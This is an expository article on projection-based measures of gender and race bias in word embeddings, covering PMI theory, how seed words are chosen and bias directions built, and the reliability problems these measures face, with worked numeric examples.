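# Measuring Bias in Word Embeddings by Projection: The Metrics and Their Assumptions

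## Word vectors and the meanings of bias

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represents a word in a computer program. An algorithm sets the numbers by processing a large body of text (a corpus) so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The method relies on the distributional hypothesis, usually credited to the linguist Zellig Harris, which holds that words that appear in similar contexts have similar meanings. Programmers have used word vectors in search engines, translation systems and sentiment classifiers because comparing two words' vectors gives a program more information about their meanings than comparing their spellings.

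The words that appear near a given word in text include words for men and women. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, measured where the names of occupations fall along a line from *he* to *she*, and other researchers have since developed related measures. Each uses a direction in the vector space to represent a difference between social groups and measures the position of other words along it. The meaning of the resulting number depends on how the vectors were produced and on what one means by "bias".

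### Length, angle and projection

A list of two numbers, such as (3, 4), represents a point on a plane or an arrow from the origin to that point. A list of 300 numbers represents a point or arrow in 300-dimensional space, and the same formulas apply.

The *dot product* of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. For (3, 4) and (1, 0) it is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. The *length* of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so (3, 4) has length 5 and (1, 0) has length 1. *Cosine similarity* divides the dot product by both lengths, which here gives 3 / (5 × 1) = 0.6. It ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the vectors. The *projection* of a vector onto a direction is the distance it reaches along that direction, with a minus sign if it points the other way. When the direction has length 1, the projection is the dot product, so projecting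 (3, 4) onto (1, 0) gives 3.

Doubling the vector to (6, 8) doubles the projection to 6 but leaves the cosine at 0.6. Choosing between these scores therefore means deciding whether the length of a word's vector should count, and length does carry information. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) cites theoretical and empirical work in which the squared length of a vector rises linearly with the logarithm of the word's frequency.

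### From co-occurrence to vectors

The usual training method in word2vec, a software package from Google researchers, is *skip-gram with negative sampling* (SGNS). The algorithm moves through the text one word at a time. Around each word it takes a window, say five words to either side, and treats everything inside the window as a context of the word in the middle. Each item in the vocabulary has two vectors, one for its appearances as the central word and one for its appearances as a context. For a pair (w, c) that really occurs, a training step adjusts the two vectors so that their dot product goes up. The algorithm then draws k context words at random and pushes their dot products with w down. For each observed pair, the quantity to maximise is

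log σ(w · c) + the sum, over the k random contexts r, of log σ(−w · r)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. One can read σ(w · c) as an estimate of the probability that the pair came from the text and not from the random draw.

Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) introduced this form of negative sampling in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. They found k between 5 and 20 useful for small corpora and 2 to 5 enough for large ones. They also discarded many occurrences of very common words such as *the*, and drew the random contexts in proportion to word frequency raised to the power 3/4. They chose these settings because they worked in practice, but each one changes the baseline for judging whether a co-occurrence is unusual. After training, most users keep the central-word vectors and discard the context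 vectors.

The natural yardstick for an unusual co-occurrence is *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

PMI(w, c) = log ( P(w, c) / ( P(w) P(c) ) )

The numerator is the probability that the two words occur together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they occurred independently. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (Stańczak, 2023) gives *female* and *wife* as a pair with high PMI. In a hypothetical corpus of a million word-context pairs, *nurse* is the word in 1,000 pairs and *she* is the context in 10,000. If the two were independent, they would be expected to occur together 10 times. If they occur together 40 times, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is log 4, about 1.39.

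Nothing in the SGNS procedure mentions PMI. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed in 2014 that it comes out all the same. Gather every term of the objective that involves one particular pair and write x for w · c. What remains is

n(w, c) log σ(x) + k · ( n(w) n(c) / N ) · log σ(−x)

with n for counts and N for the number of pairs in the corpus. Setting the derivative to zero gives n(w, c) σ(−x) = k · ( n(w) n(c) / N ) · σ(x). Since σ(x) / σ(−x) = eˣ, the best value of the dot product is

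w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

SGNS in effect compresses an enormous table whose rows are words and whose columns are contexts. Each cell holds a PMI value lowered by the constant log k. Training fits two much thinner tables of vectors so that their product reproduces the cells, which is why SGNS is said to *implicitly factorise* a shifted PMI matrix.

The shift cancels when one dot product is subtracted from another, which is useful for measuring bias. Suppose *he* accounts for 20,000 contexts in the invented corpus and occurs with *nurse* 10 times where chance predicts 20. Its PMI with *nurse* is log 0.5, about −0.69. The dot product of *nurse* with the context vector of *she*, minus its dot product with that of *he*, should then be 1.39 + 0.69, or about 2.08, whatever the value of k. This is the logarithm of 8, because *nurse* is eight times as likely near *she* as near *he*.

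The result holds exactly only when the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce every cell, and real vectors have too few. *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings* (2026) still starts from the same formula under the same condition. When Levy and Goldberg trained SGNS on 1.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, the objective ended 6 to 7 per cent from its optimum with 1,000 dimensions, and 39 per cent from it with 100 dimensions and k = 5. The Google News vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied have 300 dimensions. The objective penalises errors on frequent pairs more than errors on rare ones, so the vectors should reproduce common associations more accurately. Pairs that never occur have a PMI of minus infinity, the logarithm of zero, which no dot product can match.

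The formula relates a word vector to a *context* vector, whereas bias measures compare word vectors with other word vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues apply the formula to pairs of word vectors by assuming that the context vectors are a scaled copy of the word vectors. Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that SGNS gives similar words large dot products, although it tends to in practice. Two words can have similar vectors because they share contexts, even if they do not often appear side by side, so closeness in the space can differ from what direct counts suggest. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that the phrase *male nurse* is several times more common than *female nurse*, presumably because writers leave the expected unsaid, yet the vector for *nurse* lies closer to *female*.

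GloVe, the other dominant method in this literature, counts how often each pair of words occurs together across the corpus. It then fits vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, approximates the logarithm of the pair's count. These constants are called "bias terms", a name unrelated to social bias. According to *Why So Down?* (2019), they correlate strongly with the logarithm of the word's own count. Subtracting the log counts of two words from the log of their joint count gives their PMI, up to a constant, so GloVe seems to factorise a variant of the same table.

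### Arithmetic with words

Measuring bias along a direction assumes that a relation such as gender has a direction in the vector space. The evidence for this came from analogies. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) reported that subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman* gives a result closest to the vector for *queen*. If this works, the difference between *man* and *woman* is roughly the same as the difference between *king* and *queen*, and one can interpret that shared difference as the direction for gender.

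They built a test of 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions of this type, including a man–woman family with pairs like *brother* and *sister*. Skip-gram vectors got 55 per cent of the semantic questions right, on a strict rule that counted synonyms as errors. That is impressive for a procedure given no explicit information about gender or capital cities, but it still missed nearly half the time. The search for the nearest word also leaves out the words in the question. The answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" can therefore never be *doctor*, even if *doctor* is the closest word, so analogies obtained this way are weaker evidence of a gendered association than they look.

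*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why word pairs that differ in the same attribute are separated by the same vector. Its model treats each word as a set of yes-or-no attributes (feminine or not, royal or not), each of which independently multiplies the word's chances of appearing near other words. Because PMI is a logarithm, these multiplied effects become a sum in which each attribute adds a fixed amount to the word's vector. Changing "feminine" therefore moves every word by the same amount in the same direction. In this model the gender signal is spread over the whole vocabulary, which also explains why analogies survive when researchers delete from the corpus every co-occurrence of the pairs in question, such as *king* with *queen*. In its basic form, though, the model allows a word only to have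 an attribute or lack it. That suits *queen* better than the words bias researchers care about, such as *nurse*, which leans toward women in text without being female by definition.

Some concepts have no single direction. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that the months of the year form a circle, because how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. A straight line may therefore not fit ethnicity or age even if it fits *king* and *queen*, so each social category needs to be checked separately.

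The discussion so far concerns *static embeddings*, such as those produced by SGNS and GloVe, in which a word has one vector wherever it appears. The noun in "the nurse took his pulse" therefore shares its vector with the verb in "to nurse a grudge". Language models such as BERT and the GPT series compute *contextual embeddings*, in which each occurrence of a word gets its own vector, depending on the surrounding words. Karkada and colleagues found the same circle of months inside large language models, so the two kinds of embedding share some structure. But contextual embeddings have no single arrow from *he* to *she* to measure against, because the vectors for both words change with context.

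### Association, stereotype, harm

Researchers use "bias" for at least three different things, and a good deal of disagreement about projection measures comes from sliding between them.

In its most minimal sense, bias is a *statistical association*. Ethayarajh and colleagues define a word as unbiased with respect to the pair *male* and *female* if its two cells in the word-context table are equal. *Door* would qualify if its entries were equal, but *queen* and *nurse* both count as biased. They acknowledge that their definition does not distinguish acceptable associations from unacceptable ones. This is the sense of bias that the mathematics of PMI can address.

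A *stereotype* is an association that people hold and judge unwarranted. Bolukbasi and colleagues define stereotypes as biases widely held within a group, which covers the first condition. The second is needed to exclude associations that people hold but don't object to, such as the one between grandmothers and women. The geometry of word vectors cannot show whether an association meets either condition, so to find out which of their machine-generated analogies were stereotypes, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked ten US-based crowd workers about each one. A different panel might have classified some of the analogies differently.

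Writers on fairness commonly divide harm to people into two kinds. *Allocational harm* occurs when a system distributes resources, opportunities or errors unequally between groups. *Representational harm* occurs when a system portrays a group in a demeaning way or leaves it out. Bolukbasi and colleagues give a hypothetical example of allocational harm, in which a search engine uses word vectors to rank the near-identical web pages of computer science students. If the vectors place *computer programmer* nearer to male names, John's page ranks above Mary's, and an employer may never scroll down to hers. A system that displayed "homemaker" to its users as the female counterpart of "computer programmer" would do representational harm, whether or not anyone lost a job over it. Flattering associations can also do harm. Drawing on the psychology of "benevolent sexism", Bolukbasi and colleagues note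 that associating women with *attractive* can hurt them if it weakens their association with *professional*.

The literature uses these senses side by side. Stańczak records one definition of gender bias as systematic unequal treatment, which is close to harm, and another as language that shows preference or prejudice, which is closer to stereotype. A figure computed under Ethayarajh and colleagues' definition does not by itself support a claim of either harm or stereotype.

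A related distinction concerns where one measures. An *intrinsic metric* needs only the vectors and some lists of words; every projection score is of this type. An *extrinsic metric* looks at the behaviour of a system that uses the vectors, for instance whether a program that sorts job applications makes more mistakes about women than about men. Intrinsic metrics are far cheaper, which explains much of their popularity, but an association in the vectors is not yet a harm in an application. (Stańczak also writes of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" *probing*. That is a different distinction, between finding out which entries of a vector encode a property and finding out whether the vector encodes it at all.)

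### The steps of a projection measure

Projection measures differ in detail but follow the same steps. The analyst first chooses *seed words* to represent the groups, such as *he* and *she*, and the words to examine. The words to examine are often *neutral words*, which the analyst thinks should have no link to group membership. The analyst then builds a direction from the seed words, in the simplest case by subtracting the vector of *he* from that of *she*, and scores each examined word by its projection onto the direction or its cosine with it. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses a difference between average cosines instead, without an explicit direction.

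The method of aggregating projections can change the result. Suppose the direction is (1, 0), with *she* toward the positive end, and that *nurse* sits at (3, 4) and *engineer* at (−3, 4). Their projections are 3 and −3, which average to 0, so the occupations don't lean toward women or men overall. The average of the absolute values is 3, which measures how strongly the occupations lean regardless of direction.

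In the last step, the analyst interprets the figure as a fact about the training text, the society that produced the text, or how a system built on the vectors will affect the people it is used on.

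## Choosing seed words and building a bias direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations in the Google News vectors along a direction built from a single pair, *she* minus *he*, scaled to length 1. *Homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* were at one end and *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* at the other. They preferred the pronouns to *woman* and *man* because *she* and *he* are frequent and have fewer other senses. But subtracting one word's vector from another's keeps every difference between the words, and an analyst who relies on a single pair counts all of them as gender. For example, *gal* and *guy* also differ in how people use them, and *Mary* and *John* also differ in what was written about people with those names.

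### Combining several pairs

Averaging the differences of several pairs reduces the problem. If one pair differs by (2, 1) and another by (2, −1), the average is (2, 0), because the shared part remains and the parts specific to each pair cancel. The average difference equals the difference between the average female vector and the average male vector, so the result doesn't depend on which female word the analyst pairs with which male word.

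Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, show that the difference between average cosines in WEAT contains a direction of this kind. Call the two sets of words A and B. Write â for the average of the vectors in A after scaling each to length 1, and b̂ for the same average over B. The score of a word t is then

s(t) = (t / |t|) · (â − b̂)

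which is the projection of the scaled word vector onto a difference of averages, except that nobody has scaled â − b̂ itself to length 1.

Bolukbasi and colleagues instead combined ten pairs using *principal component analysis* (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the *principal components*. The calculation has four steps.

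1. For each pair, such as *woman* and *man*, find the midpoint of the two vectors.
2. Subtract the midpoint from both vectors, which is called centring. If d is the difference between the two words, this leaves d/2 for one word and −d/2 for the other.
3. Multiply each centred vector by itself to get a square table, 300 by 300 for 300-dimensional vectors. Average the two tables within each pair and add up the averages. The total is C = ¼ (d₁ᵀd₁ + … + d₁₀ᵀd₁₀).
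4. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard routine that splits such a table into perpendicular directions and orders them by how much of the table each accounts for. Keep the first one, g.

The result is the unit vector g that makes (g · d₁)² + … + (g · d₁₀)² as large as possible. Because the terms are squared, pairs whose words lie far apart count for more, and a difference counts the same whichever way it points along g.

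Centring removes what the two words in a pair share, such as being words for people. It also corrects an offset in the Google News vectors, where *male* and *female* both fall toward the female end of the gender direction, *female* further than *male*. Bolukbasi and colleagues speculate that phrases like *male nurse* may be the reason.

Centring can also remove the gender difference the analyst is looking for. Standard PCA software first subtracts the average of all the vectors it receives. This is harmless when the input contains both halves of every pair, because they average to zero. But if the input contains one difference per pair, all running from male to female, their average is the shared gender difference, and the software subtracts it. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, use one difference per pair and assume that the differences are "zero-mean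 centered across pairs". If the pairs do share a direction, the raw differences cannot average to zero, so their formula matches that of Bolukbasi and colleagues only if the analyst does not subtract the mean.

### Using a classifier's boundary

A gender direction can also come from a classifier trained to separate female words from male ones. A linear support vector machine (SVM) finds the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary, its *normal*, is the gender direction. This method requires a list of female words and a list of male words, but the words don't have to be paired.

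Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, used this method on a Dutch version of BERT that they trained from scratch. They took 60 pairs of gendered Dutch words, collected up to 200 occurrences of each word from the model's training text, and labelled each occurrence's vector as female or male. No word appeared in both the classifier's training data and its test data. The classifier's accuracy began near 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, and settled just above 92 per cent after the model had made about 20 passes through its training text.

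The classifier computes w · x + b and labels a vector male if the result is positive, but Klein and colleagues score words by w · x alone. Unless b is close to zero, a score of zero doesn't fall on the classifier's boundary, and the sign of a word's score can conflict with the classifier's label.

Whichever method the analyst chooses, the bias direction rests on four assumptions: the group difference is linear, so subtraction can represent it; it is roughly one-dimensional; it is the same for all seed pairs; and there are two groups. Researchers have tested the first three far more than the last.

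### Do the seed pairs agree?

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested their ten pairs against words supplied by US-based crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. One list contained words the workers considered gendered by definition, such as *waitress* and *menswear*, and another contained words for gender stereotypes, such as *sewing* and *football*. From each list, the researchers kept the 50 female and 50 male words suggested most often. They then counted how often a word was closer to the pair's seed word of the same gender. When the vectors have equal length, this is equivalent to checking the sign of the word's projection onto the difference between the pair's vectors.

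| Seed pair | Gendered by definition | Gender stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| she – he | 92% | 89% |
| her – his | 84% | 87% |
| woman – man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary – John | 75% | 87% |
| herself – himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter – son | 93% | 91% |
| mother – father | 91% | 85% |
| gal – guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl – boy | 90% | 86% |
| female – male | 84% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, so every pair carries a good deal of information about gender. With 100 words per list, gaps of three or four points between pairs could easily be chance, but some gaps are larger. *Female* and *male*, the most literal pair, did worst on stereotypes, while *Mary* and *John* did worst on definitions but well on stereotypes. The test is also easy, because the workers named the most strongly gendered words they could think of. Occupations such as *professor* lie much nearer the middle, where a small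 change in the bias direction can change the sign of a word's projection.

A second test measures how much of the variation among the ten differences lies along one line. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the first principal component explained most of the variance. For comparison, they drew 1,000 sets of ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions. Random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each component explains roughly a tenth of the variance, declining gradually from the first to the last. The drop after the first component was much steeper for the gender pairs.

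Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, report that the difference vectors of two gender seed pairs have an average cosine of 0.5 in the same Google News vectors. For differences between randomly chosen words, the average is 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.09, so the gender pairs plainly have something in common. If ten unit vectors have an average pairwise cosine of 0.5, the first component must account for at least 55 per cent of their variance, which agrees with Bolukbasi and colleagues' report that it accounts for the majority.

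Seed pairs can share a strong common direction and still give opposite results for individual words. If the directions from two pairs have a cosine of 0.5, the angle between them is 60 degrees. Suppose the first direction is (1, 0) and the second is (0.5, 0.87). A word at (0.6, −0.8) projects to 0.6 on the first and about −0.4 on the second, so it counts as female by the first pair and male by the second. If words were scattered evenly in all directions, the two pairs would give opposite results for about one word in three.

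Kresin and colleagues (2026) repeated the variance analysis in a study of GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors. The first component captured about 48 per cent of the variance, the first five nearly 80 per cent, and the first ten over 93 per cent. They don't state how many seed pairs they used, but it must have been more than ten, since ten components would capture all the variance in ten differences. They interpret the figures as support for a low-dimensional gender subspace. The first component is dominant, but more than half of the variance in the pair differences lies outside it, and most analysts use only that direction.

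That other half is harder to interpret. Some of it is surely noise or meaning peculiar to one pair, such as the use of *grandfather* but not *grandmother* as a verb ("to grandfather a regulation"). Some may be further aspects of gender. The variance figures cannot separate the two, because they describe how seed pairs differ from one another, not how much of each difference concerns gender. Kresin and colleagues add that direct bias, the average absolute projection of neutral words onto the gender direction, falls almost to zero once they remove the first component. If they measured direct bias along that same component, this result follows from the arithmetic and doesn't show that gender has only one dimension.

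Klein and colleagues present their Dutch results as agreeing with Ravfogel and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions. A classifier that used only the most informative of the model's 768 coordinates reached about 77 per cent accuracy, while one that used all the others stayed above 92 per cent. These results show that gender information isn't confined to one coordinate, but it could still lie along a single direction, because one direction can have a small component along every coordinate, just as a diagonal line on a map runs both north and east.

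### Does subtraction isolate gender?

Zhang and colleagues argue that analogies are weaker evidence for linearity than they seem. The vectors for *man* and *woman* have a cosine of 0.77, against an average of 0.13 for random pairs of words, so the difference between them is small. Adding this difference to another word's vector gives a point near that word, so the nearest permitted answer is likely to be a similar word, whether or not gender is involved. For example, the answer to "man is to apple as woman is to what?" is *apples*.

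They checked this on 550 word pairs unrelated to gender, such as countries with their capitals and singulars with their plurals. The *man*–*woman* difference "solved" 22 per cent of them, including 76 per cent of the plurals. They conclude that the famous analogy between *computer programmer* and *homemaker* results from the similarity of those two vectors (cosine 0.50), not from gender bias.

The argument is sound for analogies of the usual kind, but Zhang and colleagues take it too far when they say that the procedure Bolukbasi and colleagues used to generate their lists of analogies simply returns similar words. That procedure does require the two words in a pair to be close, but it then ranks the pairs by how nearly parallel their difference is to *she* minus *he*. *Apple* and *apples* would be close enough but should rank low. In a high-ranking pair, the difference between the words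 does resemble the difference between the pronouns, although the resemblance may come partly from aspects of the pronouns other than gender.

### When the principal component points the wrong way

Schröder and colleagues constructed a case in which PCA fails completely. Take two groups with two words each, in a plane:

- first pair: a₁ = (−1, 2) and c₁ = (1, −2)
- second pair: a₂ = (−1, −2) and c₂ = (1, 2)

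The average of the a-words is (−1, 0) and the average of the c-words is (1, 0), so the group averages differ only horizontally. The differences within the pairs, c minus a, are (2, −4) and (2, 4). Their squared horizontal parts add to 4 + 4 = 8 and their squared vertical parts to 16 + 16 = 32. The first principal component is therefore vertical and explains 32 / 40, or 80 per cent, of the variance.

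A word at (0, 1) has cosines of 0.89 and −0.89 with the two a-words, which average to zero, and the same holds for the c-words. On average, then, it is equally close to both groups. But its cosine with the principal component is 1, the highest possible, so it would count as completely biased under direct bias. A word at (1, 0) is clearly closer to the c-group, with an average cosine of 0.45 with the c-words and −0.45 with the a-words. It would still count as neutral under direct bias, because its cosine with the principal component is 0.

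This happens because PCA squares the differences. One difference points up and the other points down, so their vertical parts cancel in an average but add up when squared. The average is (2, 0), the desired horizontal direction, and the normal of a boundary between the two groups points the same way.

The word at (0, 1) is neutral only on average. It is much closer to a₁ than to c₁ and much closer to c₂ than to a₂, and these differences average to zero. Schröder and colleagues define neutrality by this average, as WEAT does. An analyst who wants a neutral word to be equally far from both members of *every* pair would call this word biased, but could not say which group it leans toward.

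Real gender pairs in static embeddings have more similar directions than the pairs in this example. The two differences in the example have a cosine of −0.6, whereas the average in the Google News vectors is 0.5. Schröder and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in BERT. Of 25 gender pairs, two had directions very unlike the rest, and the first component mostly followed those two. Leaving them out made the component represent the other 23 better. A high share of explained variance is also weak evidence that a component captures the difference between the groups' averages. In the example, the component explains 80 per cent of the variance, far above the 48 per cent that Kresin and colleagues measured, but is unrelated to that difference.

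### How word lists change the result

Zhang and colleagues tested how the choice of seed pair affects the gender assigned to individual words. They used each of the ten pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues to classify 320 professions as female or male. They measured agreement between the pairs with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.45 for scores based on cosines and 0.42 for RIPA, a projection score that keeps the length of the word's vector. Only about a quarter of the professions got the same gender from all ten pairs. Under RIPA, *surgeon* was male with *she*–*he* and female with *woman*–*man*.

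Some of these reversals are trivial, since a score near zero can change sign with a small shift. But with RIPA, changing the seed pair moved a profession's score by at least one standard deviation in 66 per cent of cases, with the standard deviation calculated from the scores of about 48,000 common words. The choice of formula mattered much less. For a fixed seed pair, RIPA and the cosine score agreed on the professions with an average kappa of 0.83.

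Ethayarajh and colleagues, who proposed RIPA, claimed that it is robust to a change of word pair as long as the two pairs have roughly the same difference vector, and gave *man*–*woman* and *king*–*queen* as an example. When Zhang and colleagues switched between these two pairs, the measured gender bias reversed direction for 91 of the 320 professions.

Capitalising the seeds can change the measured bias, because the Google News vectors include separate entries for *she* and *She*. Replacing *she*–*he* with *She*–*He* gave a kappa of 0.65 on the cosine score, and replacing *gal*–*guy* with *Gal*–*Guy* gave 0.03, which is barely better than chance. Changing the form of the word under study has similar effects. With *she*–*he*, the cosine score is male for *surgeon* but female for *surgeons*, a difference that is hard to explain by a social stereotype.

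Professions have no true gender to check the scores against, so Zhang and colleagues added 13 pairs of animal names whose gender is known, such as *hen* and *rooster*. The cosine score's average agreement with the animals' true gender was only 0.42. For a list of personality traits that psychologists regard as stereotypically feminine or masculine, agreement was 0.17. The trait result depended heavily on the seed words, with agreement of 0.45 for *mother*–*father* and 0.07 for *woman*–*man*.

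Which list of seeds researchers choose can also affect their comparisons of bias between bodies of text. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. They imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They measured the cosine similarity between six published "female" seed sets and an average vector for unpleasantness, using embeddings trained on reviews of romances and on reviews of history and biography. Some seed sets showed no notable difference between the genres and others showed a large one, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which set they used.

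How the seed words are paired can change the direction that PCA finds. Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the ten gender pairs, so that *she* might be matched with *father*, and ran PCA on vectors trained on *New York Times* articles from the spring of 2016. The original pairs produced one dominant component, with recognisably gendered words at its two ends. After shuffling, no component dominated, and the words at the ends were mixed, with *father* and *mother* on the same side. Shuffling would not have changed an average of the differences, because it leaves the two group averages the same.

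For social class, by contrast, shuffling pairs such as *richest*–*poorest* produced a component that explained more variance than the one from the proper pairs. Explained variance is therefore not a reliable guide to whether the pairing makes sense.

Even the gender direction built from properly paired seed words picked up an association specific to its corpus. The words at its male end included *pitching*, *baseball* and *syndergaard*, the surname of a New York pitcher. The direction therefore partly captures association with baseball, and words from the sports pages will tend to lean male on it.

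van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt these experiments from the published description because the original code was not public. They reproduced most of the results, including the effect of shuffling on the gender pairs and the disagreement between published "female" lists. One finding held in only some of the corpora. Antoniak and Mimno had reported that the first component explains less of the variance when two seed sets have similar average vectors. The correlation was −0.67 for artificial seed sets in Wikipedia text, and they described similar trends in their other corpora. In the replication, the relation appeared in Wikipedia and the *New York Times* but was nearly absent or slightly reversed in the two sets of book reviews.

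### Ambiguous words and names

Some of this instability comes from words with several meanings. *Man* can be an exclamation, a verb ("man the station") or a term for people in general. Its vector mixes these uses, so subtracting it from *woman* brings them all into the gender direction. For the same reason, Klein and colleagues left out the most obvious Dutch seeds, *zij* ("she" or "they") and *haar* ("her" or "hair"). They could have used grammatical labels to pick out the right sense, but judged that some of the unwanted meaning would remain, because BERT starts from the same vector for every sense of a word and separates the senses only in later layers.

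Race has no pronouns, so researchers often use names instead. This adds an assumption, that a name reliably indicates its bearer's race, and some published lists plainly violate it. Antoniak and Mimno found a list of "Black" surnames that included *Harris* and *Robinson* and a list of "white" surnames that included the same two. To measure how well a direction separates its own seed sets, they ranked the entire vocabulary along it and took the difference between the two sets' average ranks, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A pair of lists for career and family scored 0.93, and the two lists of surnames scored 0.05. A direction built from such lists has almost nothing to do with race. (Names also differ in how common they are, which affects the vectors separately.)

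Seed words can be more than one step removed from the group they represent. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, needed a Spanish word list to measure bias against migrants, and none existed. They used names that people in another study had ranked by social class, reasoning that class correlates closely with being a migrant. An association between these names and unpleasant words could therefore reflect contempt for poor people as easily as hostility to migrants.

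Group labels can replace names as seed words, but two labels may differ in more than the group they refer to. Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupations onto the difference between *minorities* and *whites*. *Parliamentarian*, *legislator* and *lawyer* were nearest to *whites*, and *butler*, *footballer* and *crooner* were nearest to *minorities*. But *minorities* is a collective term from politics and statistics, so the two words don't differ only in race, whereas *she* and *he* differ mainly in gender.

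Antoniak and Mimno also object to reducing gender to two extremes. On a line from *he* to *she*, a word for people who are neither men nor women has no distinct position. If it falls near the middle, it gets the same score as a word unrelated to gender. The method of Bolukbasi and colleagues can in principle handle more than two groups if the analyst supplies sets of three or more words instead of pairs and keeps several components. But each word then has several projections, which loses the simplicity of a single signed score.

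### Who decides which words are neutral

The neutral words need their own list, but Bolukbasi and colleagues found it quicker to list the gender-specific words and count the rest as neutral. They used dictionary definitions to pick out 218 gender-specific words from a vocabulary of 26,377, then trained a classifier on them to find others among the three million entries in the Google News vectors. The classifier labelled 6,449 entries as gender-specific.

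The classifier labelled well over 99 per cent of words correctly, but labelling every word neutral would also achieve this, because gender-specific words make up less than 1 per cent of the vocabulary. Its F-score, which combines the share of gender-specific words it found with the share of its finds that were correct, was 0.63 out of 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues say that the choice of words is subjective and should ideally suit the application.

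Sugino and Itoh (2025), in *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, argue that what counts as gender bias, and how much it matters, varies with the person and the situation. Their tool for Japanese vectors builds the gender direction by the same centring and PCA steps, but lets the user decide how much of the gender component to remove from each category of words. This makes the judgement visible, but it is still subjective, and two users can reasonably end up with different vectors.

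Whether an analyst needs a list of neutral words also depends on what they want to measure. If they want to describe the associations in a text, the words don't have to be neutral, and they can project *nun* or *beard* as well as *engineer*. They need the list when they call a non-zero score a bias that should not be there.

### Grammatical gender

In many languages nouns for things have a gender too. The Spanish word for science, *ciencia*, is feminine and takes feminine articles and adjectives, which shape its vector because they appear in the surrounding text. Klein and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Gonen and colleagues that compared pairs of nouns for inanimate things in German and Italian with their English translations. Nouns that shared a grammatical gender were closer together than their translations in English, where articles and adjectives don't change with a noun's gender.

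In a language with grammatical gender, a gender direction built from the words for *woman* and *man* therefore mixes association with women and grammatical gender. A positive score for *ciencia* might mean only that people write *la ciencia*. The same problem affects job titles. Bartl and colleagues found in 2020 that German titles with the feminine ending *-in* were more strongly associated with words for women in all professions, including those with about as many women as men.

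Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found this problem in the existing Spanish version of WEAT, whose word lists were literal translations from English. The nouns for science and mathematics (*ciencia*, *geometría*) and the nouns for art (*escultura*, *novela*) were almost all feminine. The English test measures whether science is more closely associated with male words and art with female words. In the Spanish version, grammatical gender moves both lists closer to the female words, and because the lists are not balanced for grammatical gender, the comparison between them reflects grammar as well as stereotype.

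To fix this, they replaced many of the nouns with adjectives that have masculine and feminine forms, and included both forms, such as *científico* and *científica* instead of *ciencia*. Suppose, with invented figures, that grammar moves a word by 0.10 toward its own gender and that a stereotype moves both forms by 0.05 toward men. If female is positive, *científica* scores 0.05 and *científico* scores −0.15. Their average is −0.05, which is the effect of the stereotype alone. The grammatical effect cancels exactly only if it is the same size in both directions, which is not guaranteed, particularly where speakers also use the masculine form for people in general.

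In a 2019 study that Klein and colleagues also summarise, Zhou and colleagues built two directions, one from the grammatical gender of ordinary nouns and one from words such as *man* and *woman*. Occupation words were symmetrical about zero on the grammatical direction. On the second direction, female occupation words lay further toward the female side than male ones did toward the male side.

The literal translations also had problems unrelated to grammar. They kept the name *Amy*, which is uncommon in Spanish-speaking communities and suggests the upper class there. *Firearms* became *arma de fuego*, though speakers would normally say *armas*. Most vocabularies would also have no vector for *arma de fuego* because it is a three-word phrase.

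### Testing a seed list

Antoniak and Mimno recommend running every measurement with several seed sets and publishing all the seed words with the reasons for choosing them. This means reporting a range of scores. If *surgeon* leans male with some reasonable seed pairs and female with others, its gender lean is unknown, and a single precise score would hide that. If *nurse* leans female with all of them, the result at least does not come from the choice of seeds.

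The usual significance tests don't measure how much a result depends on the choice of seed words. A permutation test reshuffles the words already on the lists, so it can't show how the result would change with other words. Antoniak and Mimno retrained the vectors on resampled text 20 times for each corpus. This method shows how much the result depends on which documents were included, but it also uses the same seeds throughout.

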